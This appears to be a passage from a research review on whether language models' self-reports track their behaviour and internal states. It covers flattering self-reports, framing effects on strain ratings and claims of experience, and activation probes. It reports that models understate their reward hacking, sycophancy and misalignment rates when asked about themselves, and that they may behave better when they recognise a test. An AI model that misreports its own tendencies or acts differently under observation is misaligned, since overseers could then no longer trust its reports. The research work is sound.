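The researchers dropped any combination of model and evaluation in which the behaviour never varied or the repeats correlated below 0.5. When repeats correlate at 0.5, the highest correlation a predictor can be expected to reach with the behaviour is about 0.71. This left 93 of 108 combinations. In nine of the 15 they dropped, the model never showed the behaviour.

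The twelve models include three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) twice, with and without reasoning, so there are nine distinct models. Blandfort and Pawar chose between versions of each prompt on a development set and wrote down thirteen predictions about the results. They then scored the test set once. Nine predictions held, one held in part and three failed.

### Accuracy without "you"

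The table gives average correlations with measured behaviour on the test set.

| Information in the prompt | Model asked about itself | Same model asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Showing the models the exact items helped a lot, but asking about "you" rather than about AI assistants in general didn't help. With the items shown, the difference between the two questions was −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.03. The average measured behaviour of the other models, which involves no questions, was the best predictor of a model's behaviour, at +0.53.

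Averaging raises the +0.35 in the last column, so identity transfer is a fairer test. It scores one model's answers about itself against every model's behaviour. Answers based on self-knowledge should best fit the model that gave them. With the items shown, and excluding constant answers, they fitted its own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' at +0.25. On the development set, the advantage for a model's own behaviour had seemed to come from PropensityBench (+0.21) and Capability (+0.17). Blandfort and Pawar predicted the same for the test set, but the figures there were −0.11 and +0.03.

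Records of a model's own behaviour gave it no special advantage either. When six models each read the measured rates of all six and predicted the remaining rates, they predicted them as well from another model's record (+0.25) as from their own (+0.24).

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found much the same with different behaviours. It recorded how models carried out 86 everyday tasks, including whether they asked clarifying questions or searched the web. It then had 14 models choose the option that best described their usual behaviour on 23 such points. A model's choice matched its own most common behaviour 50.9% of the time and other models' 48.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choice. The questions referred to "the assistant", although the instructions said they were about the model's own behaviour, so the wording may have encouraged generic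 answers.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence. Models predicted single outputs, such as the fourth word of a reply or the side they would take in a moral dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But in one of the four tasks, a fresh copy of the model had to guess a secret word from clues the model had written. A copy could do well because it makes the same word associations, without predicting anything about itself.

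That is a case of a broader objection by Song, Hu and Mahowald, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* summarises. They found that models predict similar models better. A model is most similar to itself, so it should predict itself best even without special access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tried to give the predictors equal knowledge. It trained two small models, one of which was the model being predicted, on the same data about that model's behaviour. The other model predicted the behaviour just as well.

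Predicting a single output is also different from predicting a general tendency. A model might be able to predict its next word but not how often it gives in to users.

### How much there was to know

A generic answer can only be beaten where a model departs from the average. Suppose its rate in each condition is g + s, where g is what models share and s is particular to this one. Let G and S be their variances, with G + S = 1, and suppose the model knows g only with an error that also has variance 1. If g, s and the error are independent, then

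generic answer (g + error): correlation = G / √(G + 1)

answer with full self-knowledge (g + s + error): correlation = 1 / √2

| Share particular to the model (S) | Generic answer | Full self-knowledge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 97% | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

In the first row, even a model that knew s perfectly would look almost the same as one that knew nothing about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share from the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average:

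share particular to the model = 1 − (correlation / noise ceiling)²

The estimate is about 4% for Capability, where models find the same subjects hard, and 10% for reward hacking. Equal scores on these two mean very little. The estimates are much higher for PropensityBench (62%), the airline transfers (69%), DiscrimEval (76%) and the airline policy violations (97%), though they depend on which models are in the pool.

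The results on those four evaluations are mixed. With the items shown, the two questions tied at +0.26 on DiscrimEval, and the generic question scored higher on PropensityBench, +0.43 to +0.06. The question about "you" did better by 0.20 on both airline evaluations. Each airline result is based on only seven conditions, and a single correlation over seven points has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference could easily be chance. It still leaves some room for self-knowledge on the airline evaluations, where there was most to know. The models also saw only the opening of each airline conversation, which makes a poor score on these evaluations hard to interpret.

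Failing to find an average difference doesn't prove there is none. Before scoring the test set, Blandfort and Pawar decided to treat an advantage for "you" smaller than 0.05 as negligible. On the eight evaluations covered by their predictions, the upper end of the interval for the advantage was +0.04, just below that limit. Their comparison of frontier and smaller models was less conclusive. Frontier models' self-reports were better by 0.02, but the interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17.

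Item-informed answers about "you" also contained a little information that the other models' behaviour didn't. They still correlated with behaviour at +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20) after controlling for the other models' average. This might be self-knowledge, or the answers may reflect general features of the items that the average didn't capture.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did nothing harmful in any of the 24 agentic-misalignment conditions, with 20 samples in each. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its self-report could be right about ordinary use and still score badly. The study did not control for this.

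### What the word "you" does change

Asking about "you" made the answers more favourable but not more accurate. The table shows the average error of each kind of answer when the prompt only described the situation. Negative values mean the models predicted too low a rate.

| Evaluation | About "you" | About AI agents in general | Change due to "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −0.02 | +0.31 | −0.32 |
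| Agentic misalignment | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| MASK | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| Sycophancy | −0.08 | +0.05 | −0.13 |
| PropensityBench | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| τ²-bench, policy | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Capability | −0.08 | −0.15 | +0.07 |

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, asking about "you" instead of AI assistants in general lowered the predicted rate by 0.15 on average. The drop was 0.09 when the exact items were shown. On Capability, where a high rate reflects well on the model, asking about "you" raised the predicted rate, so models don't simply give lower numbers about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so they present it as descriptive.

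A more flattering answer can also be more accurate. On reward hacking, the average answer about "you" was almost exactly right, and the generic answer was far too high. Across all nine evaluations, the generic question had a smaller average bias (−0.07 against −0.19) because some of its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but its typical error was slightly larger (0.27 against 0.25). The generic question is a good check on a self-report, but these figures don't show that it gives better estimates of individual rates.

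The effect may not be limited to questions about "you". On PropensityBench, six models answered the same questions about themselves and each other by name. All six gave the same flat denial for every named model, including their competitors. Only the question about AI agents in general produced graded answers. Naming any particular model may be enough to make the question sound like an accusation.

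Spelling out the misbehaviour had a similar effect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's estimate of its own reward hacking rate averaged 75% when the question used general terms, but was 0% when the prompt specified that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points.

Language models also showed social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, in personality tests that Salecha and colleagues gave them in 2023. PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 recognised the test about half the time, and their answers shifted less than half as much as GPT-4's when the number of questions per prompt rose from one to ten. Recognition is only loosely related to the size of the shift, since Claude 3 Haiku's answers shifted less than either model's. Reversing every item roughly halved GPT-4's shift but left it in the desirable direction, so a general tendency to agree can't explain all of it.

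Salecha and colleagues asked only about the model itself, so their results don't show whether a model that recognises a personality test would also describe a *typical* assistant more favourably. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) also lacks a question about assistants in general. Its 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average and chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time, but a rating and a share of choices are on different scales.

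Assigning a model a different identity is a more direct test. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) told models either their true identity or that they were another model, and the models' evaluations shifted to favor whatever matched the assigned identity. The preference therefore depends on the identity given in the prompt, though it may also reveal something about the model.

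Telling a model to be honest doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *AgentHabit* instructed models to report what they usually do rather than what an ideal assistant should do. The models still reported openly admitting their mistakes 96.4% of the time, compared with 22.9% in their recorded behaviour.

### Asking without requiring a confession

If models know their harmful tendencies but avoid stating them, a less incriminating question should reveal that knowledge. In Blandfort and Pawar's paired comparison, the model reads two situations and says which one would make it more likely to take the action. It never has to state a rate, and it can't answer "neither" unless the experimenter allows a tie. From descriptions alone, paired comparison reached a correlation of +0.22, compared with +0.04 for direct self-report. On PropensityBench, where direct self-report scored zero, it reached +0.21.

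So the flat denials did conceal some usable knowledge. But it may well have been general knowledge, because the generic question also did better than direct self-report on that evaluation, at +0.26. Comparing two situations may also be easier than putting a number on one.

The list experiment, borrowed from survey research, hides the individual answer completely. The respondent sees a list of behaviours and reports only *how many* apply. Some lists include the sensitive behaviour and others leave it out, so that

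estimated rate = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

If the averages are 2.3 and 1.9, the difference gives an estimated rate of 40%, even though no single answer contains an admission. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with six models on four evaluations, using 100 runs per condition. The correlation between the estimated rates and behaviour was +0.00 (interval −0.09 to +0.10). Hiding the answer didn't uncover any self-knowledge, but the method assumes that a model adds up its separate answers, and the model may just produce a plausible total.

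Some prompts did work on individual models. Asking Llama 4 Maverick a slangy question that included a remark that models do this all the time raised its correlation on PropensityBench from about zero to about +0.47. The other models the researchers tried gave flat denials or noise in response to the same prompt. An experimenter who tested only Maverick might have concluded that informal language reveals hidden self-knowledge.

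### Which words made the difference

The original pair of questions differed in more than the subject. The generic version had an extra introduction and asked about 100 agents instead of 100 situations. Both versions addressed the model as "you" when describing the situation, so a model might have answered the generic question by imagining itself in that position.

Blandfort and Pawar therefore varied the subject of the final question independently of the wording of everything before it. They wrote third-person versions that kept the same facts in the same order and were about the same length. The table gives correlations for six models on the development set.

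| Final question asks about | Description addresses "you" | Description in third person | Items shown, instructions address "you" | Items shown, instructions in third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| A typical AI assistant | +0.19 | +0.06 | +0.37 | +0.38 |

Changing only the subject of the final question reproduced the generic advantage when the usual description was used, so the introduction and the reference to 100 agents don't explain it. The advantage disappeared when the description was in the third person. Blandfort and Pawar treat this second comparison as the cleanest and conclude that the subject makes no difference to accuracy.

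That conclusion is much better supported when the models see the items. Answers to both questions were then moderately accurate (+0.37 and +0.38), so a loss of accuracy could have appeared. Without the items, the third-person scores were only +0.07 and +0.06, which left hardly any accuracy to lose. Rewriting the generic question in the third person had already lowered its score from +0.19 to +0.06, a larger effect than changing the subject, and the reason is unclear.

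The two questions produced equally accurate answers, but the answers differed. With the usual description, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about a typical assistant. The explanations some models gave suggest that they tended to state a policy ("I would not") when asked about "you" and to estimate a frequency when asked about assistants in general. The conditions also ranked somewhat differently under the two questions, so the generic answer isn't just the self-report with the flattery removed.

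### Disowning distress but not warmth

Blandfort and Pawar attribute their results to a shared picture of AI assistants that models learn from text, and to a favourable bias added by the word "you". They argue that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* divides the self-description itself into two parts and traces both to post-training.

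The theory concerns statements about inner life. Scale B covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Scale A covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions such as gaining power. According to the theory, post-training teaches models to describe themselves as warm (persona installation) and discourages them from claiming the more troubling states (attribution gating).

Plisiecki and colleagues, who developed the theory, compared 67 models before and after post-training. On a scale from 0 to 1, B rose by an average of 0.20, with increases in 62 models. A hardly changed on average, but it changed drastically in some models, falling from 0.47 to 0.08 in Qwen3.5-35B. Among post-trained models, larger ones tended to have lower A scores (r = −0.42), which wasn't true before post-training (r = +0.11). The researchers hadn't predicted that pattern and say it needs confirming.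 They also had to restrict models that hadn't been post-trained to numerical answers, while the post-trained models answered as chatbots, so the measured changes include the effect of different answer formats.

Evidence of gating comes from comparing how assistants answer as themselves with how they answer as a simulated person. In a group of 41 assistants, the quarter with the lowest A scores endorsed distress items at 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a simulated person. For the quarter with the highest scores, endorsement rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. The low scorers could evidently produce the content but didn't apply it to themselves.

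This is counterfactual framing, but a true report might well change here, because people feel distress and a model that doesn't should give a higher answer for a person than for itself. The gap shows that the low-scoring models distinguish the two subjects, but it can't show that they are concealing anything. The theory accordingly includes no claim about whether models have experiences. Asking about a typical AI assistant would be a closer comparison, and would show whether models deny distress only in themselves or in AI systems generally.

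### A cue in the wording or knowledge behind it

Suppose a model has learned that good assistants don't give in to users, and so it says that it rarely does. Whether this counts as a wording cue is partly a matter of definition, since the question prompts the answer and the model's own disposition plays no part in it. But the information comes from training, and the question only elicits it. By contrast, the tendency to give a flattering number when asked about "you" depends on a word that an experimenter can replace.

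The difference matters because removing a suggestive word from a question doesn't remove the model's background knowledge of how assistants behave. The model can use that knowledge to predict the conditions in which assistants tend to give in, so it can also improve the correlation between self-reports and behaviour across conditions, which a constant bias in every answer wouldn't do. Distinguishing background knowledge from self-knowledge requires comparing models or examining behaviour in which the model departs from the norm.

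| Source of the prediction | Pull of "you" | General knowledge of AI assistants | Information particular to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Other models, asked about themselves | Yes | Yes | No |

The generic-subject control has a possible weakness. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models saw exam questions and predicted how a named model would do on them. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own behaviour (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question seems to engage the model's own ability to answer it, and this affects its predictions about any model. A model could therefore use information about itself whether asked about "you" or about AI assistants in general, and score equally well on both. Other models' answers about themselves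 don't have this problem, so the study needs both controls.

Song, Yang and colleagues tested whether the question alone favours particular answers. For four models, they measured how likely each description of a behaviour was as a continuation of the question, with no options listed. The most likely description matched the models' questionnaire answers on only 33.7% of the 23 points, so by this measure the models weren't simply choosing the most likely continuation. But the measure is crude, because adjusting for the descriptions' length in a different way changed most of the results.

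Blandfort and Pawar's most direct test for what "you" adds uses subtraction. For each condition they calculated

answer about "you" − answer about a typical assistant

and checked whether it tracked

the model's own rate − the other models' average rate

If "you" brought in self-knowledge, the gap between the answer about "you" and the answer about AI assistants in general should be larger for behaviors the model shows more than others do. General knowledge that contributes equally to both answers cancels out of this gap, and a constant flattering shift doesn't affect a correlation. Across the four pairs of questions in the phrasing experiment, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and every interval included zero. The test can't detect self-knowledge that affects both answers equally, because that cancels out too.

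## Suggestive surrounding text and neutral controls

Text around a question can bias the answer even when the question is worded neutrally. Suppose a language model reads that a tool will relieve its strain, uses the tool, and then rates its strain from 1 to 7. A neutral-prompt ablation would remove the suggestion by replacing it with neutral text. Rewording the rating question, or asking about a typical AI assistant instead, would leave the suggestion in place.

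Comparing suggestive text with a neutral control is informative only if the control is really neutral, and neutral text is hard to write. The comparison also assumes that the suggestive text changed only the model's answer, not the state it describes. If a calming message can make a model calmer, in whatever sense a model can be calm, then a lower anxiety rating afterwards may be accurate.

### A tool that changes nothing

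In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible task without telling them it was impossible. They had to submit data to a validation system that rejected every submission with a new demand. With every action, the model also had to describe its current state in a few words and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider used an impossible task because real progress could have justified a lower rating. No run succeeded, so the models' situation stayed the same throughout.

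In Szeider's treatment runs, the models also had a reset tool, described as recommended for "elevated processing strain or resistance" and able to restore a neutral state. Calling it only produced a message that the reset was complete. In the control runs, the second tool was a status check that reported all services were running normally.

Szeider compared the rating a model gave when it called the second tool with the rating it gave on its next action. After the reset tool, ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. The table shows the average change for each model and includes three further versions of the experiment.

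| | Reset tool | Status check | Relief in description only | Relief in reply only | Reset tool, told to ignore framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.48 (16 uses) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −0.90 | never used the tool |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −1.12 |

Ratings fell by 0.87 points more after the reset tool than after the status check, so taking a break from failed submissions doesn't fully explain the fall. The difference was clear for Opus and Gemini, borderline for Grok and not significant for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's ratings averaged only 2.08 before it used the reset tool, which left them little room to fall. The control figures for Opus and Gemini come from only 10 and 11 uses of the status check.

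The models chose when to call each tool, which complicates the comparison. The reset tool's description included an instruction to use it when they noticed strain. If they called it when their ratings happened to be at a peak, the next rating would probably have been lower anyway. Szeider replies that the models also chose when to run the status check. But the status check's description didn't mention strain, so they had less reason to run it at a peak.

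Comparing whole sessions provides better evidence, because the timing of the calls can't explain a difference between sessions. Between the first ten actions and those after the fortieth, Grok's average rating rose by 1.26 points in the runs with the reset tool and by 2.78 in the control runs. The rise was also much smaller with the reset tool for Opus (0.65 against 1.60) and GPT-5.1 (0.47 against 1.74). Gemini's rise was only slightly smaller (0.62 against 0.75), so timing may explain more of its large immediate drop.

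The words the models chose changed much less than the numbers they gave. Positive descriptions such as "calm" or "hopeful" made up 34.5% of all descriptions before the reset and 39.4% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Finding the text responsible

The reset tool contains two pieces of suggestive text, the description the model reads in advance and the reply it gets back. Szeider neutralised one at a time. When only the description suggested relief, ratings fell by 1.29 points on average, about as much as when both did. Szeider concludes that the description is the main cause. That fits the results for GPT-5.1 and Grok well, but Gemini's ratings fell just as far when only the reply suggested relief.

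The replacement texts weren't entirely neutral. The new description still offered to reset the model's processing state and give it "a fresh start", and the new reply still confirmed the reset. Every version therefore suggested some relief in both the description and the reply, which could explain why Gemini's ratings fell by about the same amount in each. A cleaner test would pair the relief description with a reply that only acknowledged the call.

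Szeider also added an instruction telling the models that their ratings should reflect only whether submissions were succeeding or failing, and that any language about strain or baselines was cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell significantly after the reset. The estimated change for Gemini was −2.41, but the way the statistical model weighs the runs inflates that figure, and the plain average over Gemini's uses of the tool was −1.71. Whether the instruction worked in the other two models is unclear, because Opus stopped using the tool altogether and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable estimate.

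These instructed runs are the strongest part of the study. In the main experiment, the prompt did not link the strain rating to success at the task, so a model could lower its rating without contradicting the prompt. In the instructed runs, the prompt defined the rating as a measure of task progress, so lowering it after a tool fixed no submissions was a mistake, regardless of the model's internal state.

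The model could make that mistake for several reasons. It may infer what rating the experimenter expects, as Orne's subjects did. It may also report relief to stay consistent with its earlier request for it. Triggering the reset automatically at random moments would help separate these explanations and would also remove the timing problem.

### Claims of subjective experience

Surrounding text has an even larger effect on whether models claim to have experiences. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) gave seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a prompt meant to turn their processing on itself. They told each model to "focus on any focus itself", to keep feeding its output back into its input, and to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations". After the model replied, they asked what, "if anything",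 was "the direct subjective experience" in the current state of the interaction. Another language model judged whether the answer reported an experience.

Three controls used the same final query. In the history control, the model first wrote about the Roman Empire, building on its earlier output. In the conceptual control, it first generated ideas about consciousness. In the third control, it received only the query. The table shows the share of each model's 50 trials in which the judge found a report of experience.

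| | Self-referential prompt | History | Ideas about consciousness | Query only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 100% | 82% | 22% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (each) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For six of the models, whether they reported subjective experience depended almost entirely on the text before the query. Berg and colleagues argue that self-referential processing is responsible, since prompting the models only to think about consciousness produced almost no such reports. They don't claim that the models are conscious.

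The final query suggests an experience without strictly presupposing one. The words "if anything" allow the answer "none", which six models gave or implied in almost every control trial. But the wording calls for a description rather than a yes or no, and whose experience is unspecified. After a long passage about focusing on focus, a model could reasonably take the query as a request to describe what that passage conveys. Berg and colleagues chose the indirect wording because direct questions about consciousness often trigger denials that developers have trained into models.

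The judge counted a report in every trial where Claude 4 Opus received the query alone. Yet the two excerpts that Berg and colleagues publish as typical of this condition express uncertainty, and in one the model begins by saying that it can't identify a clear subjective experience. Either the excerpts aren't typical or the judge counted some uncertain answers as reports.

### What the controls leave out

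The self-referential prompt differs from the controls in more than its topic. It rules out abstract explanations, such as the usual denial, "As an AI language model, I do not have subjective experience", while the controls contain no such ban. The judge's instructions also count an intellectual answer as no report and a minimal direct description as a report. A model that follows the prompt therefore has to write in the style that the judge counts as a report.

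Berg and colleagues repeated the experiment with five wordings of the self-referential prompt and got consistently high rates. But all five include an instruction to avoid abstract or third-person explanation, so the repetition can't show whether that instruction matters. A better control would keep the instruction and change what the model attends to, for example by asking it to focus on the colour blue without explaining it.

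The conceptual control may also make models less likely to report experiences. Claude 4 Opus reported them less often after writing about consciousness, and Berg and colleagues suggest that this is because mentioning the subject triggers its trained disclaimer. If the same thing happens in the other models, their near-zero rates don't show that thinking about consciousness is not enough to produce reports. The control would not be neutral, because it would contain a cue toward denial.

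In a further experiment, Berg and colleagues asked the models to describe their current state in exactly five adjectives. The answers were more alike across models after the self-referential prompt (an average similarity of 0.657) than after the history prompt (0.628), the query alone (0.603) or the conceptual prompt (0.587). The researchers see this as a sign that independently trained models settle into a shared state.

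A simpler explanation is that the models took their adjectives from the prompts. In the example for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adjectives were "focused", "present", "recursive", "self-referential" and "disciplined". All but "recursive" appear in the prompt or are forms of words in it. The history prompt includes the phrase "an informative text" and an instruction to remain disciplined, and models answered with adjectives such as "informative", "historical" and "disciplined". The two prompts that supply the most usable adjectives also produced the most similar answers. Counting only words absent from the prompt would show how much similarity remains.

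### Roleplay and trained denials

Berg and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to test whether models that claim experience are playing along with a mystical-sounding exercise. They weakened or strengthened features related to deception and roleplay while the model answered. Features are directions in a model's activations that researchers have matched to recognisable themes. After the self-referential prompt, the model said it was conscious in 96% of trials with these features weakened and 16% with them strengthened. Strengthening the features should have made the claims more common if they were roleplay, but it made them less common.

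This experiment used a much more direct question, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?", followed by a request for an honest answer, so the vagueness of the first query can't explain these claims. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the model was also more truthful with the features weakened (44%) than with them strengthened (20%). Berg and colleagues suggest that the models may be roleplaying their denials.

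Weakening the features may also just relax the training to deny consciousness. The main reply is that the same changes had no effect in the three control conditions, where the model never claimed to be conscious in 20 trials each. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the features could have the same underlying effect in every condition but barely change a rate that is already near zero. In the formula for a leading question, rates of 96% and 16% correspond to values of about +3.2 and −1.7 inside the sigmoid. Suppose, for illustration, that removing the self-referential prompt lowers both values by 8. The rates become 0.8% and less than 0.01%, and 20 trials at 0.8% would produce no claims about 85% of the time.

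Changing a model's activations can also make it more likely to say yes. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that a model that always answered "no" to an absurd question said "yes" in up to 12–16% of cases when they injected an unrelated concept. This effect can't account for the whole result, because those rates are far below 96% and adding a concept differs from weakening a feature. Weakening random features by the same amount would be the natural way to check for it.

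Kaiser and Enderby, by contrast, found evidence against the view that the denials are insincere. They trained classifiers to read from a model's activations whether it takes the true answer to a question to be yes or no. The training questions had known answers, and some prompts told the model to always say yes or always say no, so that the classifiers would learn to separate the model's apparent belief from its output. When models denied being sentient, the classifiers gave no clear sign that the models believed otherwise. The questions were asked without a self-referential prompt, so the result counts against a hidden belief under normal conditions but doesn't tell us what happens in Berg's condition.

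Berg and colleagues acknowledge that separating trained denials from anything deeper would require models without post-training. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) takes a similar approach, tracking how two families of small open models describe themselves through 66 stages of initial training and, in one family, three stages of post-training. The standard denial was almost absent from the initial training text but common in the example dialogues used later. The first stage of post-training made first-person AI language the default, and a later stage suppressed the remaining claims of consciousness.

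Chat systems wrap each message in hidden markers that show whose turn it is. In Šekrst's tests, leaving out these markers changed the models' self-descriptions more than any deliberate rewording did. The post-trained models mostly went back to describing themselves as they had before post-training. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained affirmation, because training explains the words in both cases. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the much larger models Berg and colleagues used.

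Evidence from model activations also suggests that post-training links denials of consciousness to safety. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026) compared two directions in a model's activations, one associated with claiming consciousness and the other with safety. The two were nearly unrelated before post-training, but afterwards they were partly opposed in the middle and later layers. Pushing the model toward claims of consciousness also changed its answers about religion, hope and freedom. The claim seems to come with a more human way of answering in general, which makes it hard to interpret as a report about only one internal state.

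### When the text changes the state

Nothing so far rules out the possibility that the surrounding text changed the model and the report described the change correctly. Szeider compares this to a placebo. A patient who reports less pain after taking a sugar pill is accurate, because expecting relief has reduced the pain. A description of a calming tool might similarly change a model's processing.

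A small addition to the formula shows why answers alone can't settle this. Let x now stand for a passing state that can take any value, and suppose the surrounding text changes it:

x = x₀ + k·w

Here x₀ is the state without the suggestive text, w is the lean of the text and k is how strongly the text alters the state. Putting this into the formula gives

d·x + c·w = d·x₀ + (d·k + c)·w

An experimenter who changes only the text sees the combined effect, d·k + c. A model with no self-knowledge whose answers are strongly influenced by the wording (d = 0, c = 1.5) responds exactly like one that accurately reports a changed state (d = 1.5, k = 1, c = 0). Szeider accepts this and concludes only that the ratings can't serve as evidence of progress on the task, which holds in both cases.

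To tell whether suggestive wording changes a model's internal state or only its answer, a researcher needs to measure the state without relying on the answer. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) found that, before the model had written anything, prompts that invited introspection activated an internal direction connected with self-examination 2.5 times as strongly as prompts that played introspection down. The framing changed the model's internal activity, but any prompt does that, and this direction may only reflect that the prompt is about introspection.

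Martorell and Bianchi took measurements before and after asking a question. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. To build a probe for wellbeing, the researchers had a model answer neutral questions once as a sad assistant and once as a happy one, and used the difference in average activations to define a direction v. The probe score for activations h is then

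score = h · v

The researchers built similar probes for interest, focus and impulsivity. As a reasonable check, they told the models to reply in, for example, the happiest or most focused way possible. The probes passed, with higher scores than under the opposite instruction in all 32 combinations of model and state.

After each reply, the researchers added the rating question to a copy of the conversation, while the original continued without it. This let them compare the start of the model's answer to the rating question with the start of its next ordinary reply.

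Probe scores shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations after the rating question, and by the same median after a question about reply length. The shifted scores reflected little of the usual state. Scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50. Scores at the start of an answer to an inserted question correlated much less with those at the start of the next ordinary reply, with medians of 0.12 for the rating question and 0.15 for the question about length.

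All the questions demanded a single digit, whereas the probes came from replies written in prose. A model about to produce a digit may well have quite different activations from one about to write a paragraph, whatever its mood, so the shift in scores is not good evidence that the questions made models happier or sadder. The equal effect of the length question fits this explanation, as does the fact that all six types of question moved the scores in the same direction on average. The result still matters for self-reports, because the model's state when it answers is no longer the one the researcher wanted to know about.

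### What the ratings draw on

The ratings followed the state after the question much more closely than the state before it. The probe explained 2.0% of the variation before the question and 13.6% after it. These figures cover different combinations of model and state, but the gap remains when all 32 combinations are included (1.0% against 8.4%). Over the ten turns, the wellbeing, interest and focus scores fell while the models' ratings of the same states rose.

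Part of the 13.6% could be circular. A model that is about to output an 8 must already represent that answer in some form, and the probe may pick it up. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this and also tested directly whether the measured states affect the ratings. They added the probe's direction to the activations, or subtracted it, throughout the conversation and the answer. The rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state.

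The ratings therefore reflect internal information as well as the text. The evidence is weaker for the two smallest Llama models, where the researchers compared each probe's direction with 20 random directions of the same size. The probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of eight cases. In the other four, at least one random direction moved the rating as much.

In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they also varied when the push happened. The table shows how many points higher the rating was with a push toward the high end of the state than with a push toward the low end.

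| State | Throughout | Only before the question | From the question onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Except for focus, a push that ended before the question had almost no effect on the number the model gave, even though it moved the probe score during the preceding reply by at least nine standard deviations. The model could have used that reply when it produced the number, but it mostly didn't. Asking how it had felt while writing its last reply, instead of how it felt now, barely increased the effect.

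The ratings also don't seem to be about the particular state in the question. A rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in 9 of 32 cases, compared with about 8 expected if the probes had been assigned at random. Changing whom the question was about also made little difference. A model's ratings of itself correlated with its ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) almost as strongly as with its ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44). The user and the assistant may have shared a mood in some conversations, but if the ratings mainly reflected the model's own state, the gap between these correlations should have been larger.

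All of these results come from one question template, without reasoning, in models far smaller than Szeider's. Among these models, the larger ones were somewhat better at separating themselves from the user, but their ratings didn't track the earlier state any more closely.

### Telling a cue from a changed state

Martorell and Bianchi's results make the placebo reading of Szeider's experiment more plausible, since the ratings can depend on an internal state that the prompt has altered. But if the ratings depend mostly on the state at the moment of answering, a lower rating after the reset would reveal little about the strain, if any, during the earlier failed submissions. The direct test would be to compare probe readings from before and after the relief text, which nobody has done yet.

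Another check is to measure both the report and some behaviour that the state should affect, once with the suggestive text and once with the neutral text.

| | Behaviour stays the same | Behaviour changes too |
|---|---|---|
| Report stays the same | No sign of a cue | The report misses a real change |
| Report changes | Probably a wording cue | The report may be accurate |

In Szeider's task, the behaviour might be how soon a model gives up or how careful its submissions are. If a model that reports less strain also keeps trying for longer, that supports the placebo reading but doesn't prove it, because the same text could influence the report and the behaviour separately. The questionnaires in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues probably influenced both separately for sycophancy, where reports and behaviour agreed only while the questionnaire was still in the conversation.

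The objection is weaker for dispositions than for passing states. A paragraph about calming tools shouldn't change how often a model gives in to users in other conversations, so if it changes the model's answer about how often that happens, it has changed only the report. But the paragraph might change the model's current strain, so a different strain rating could still be accurate.

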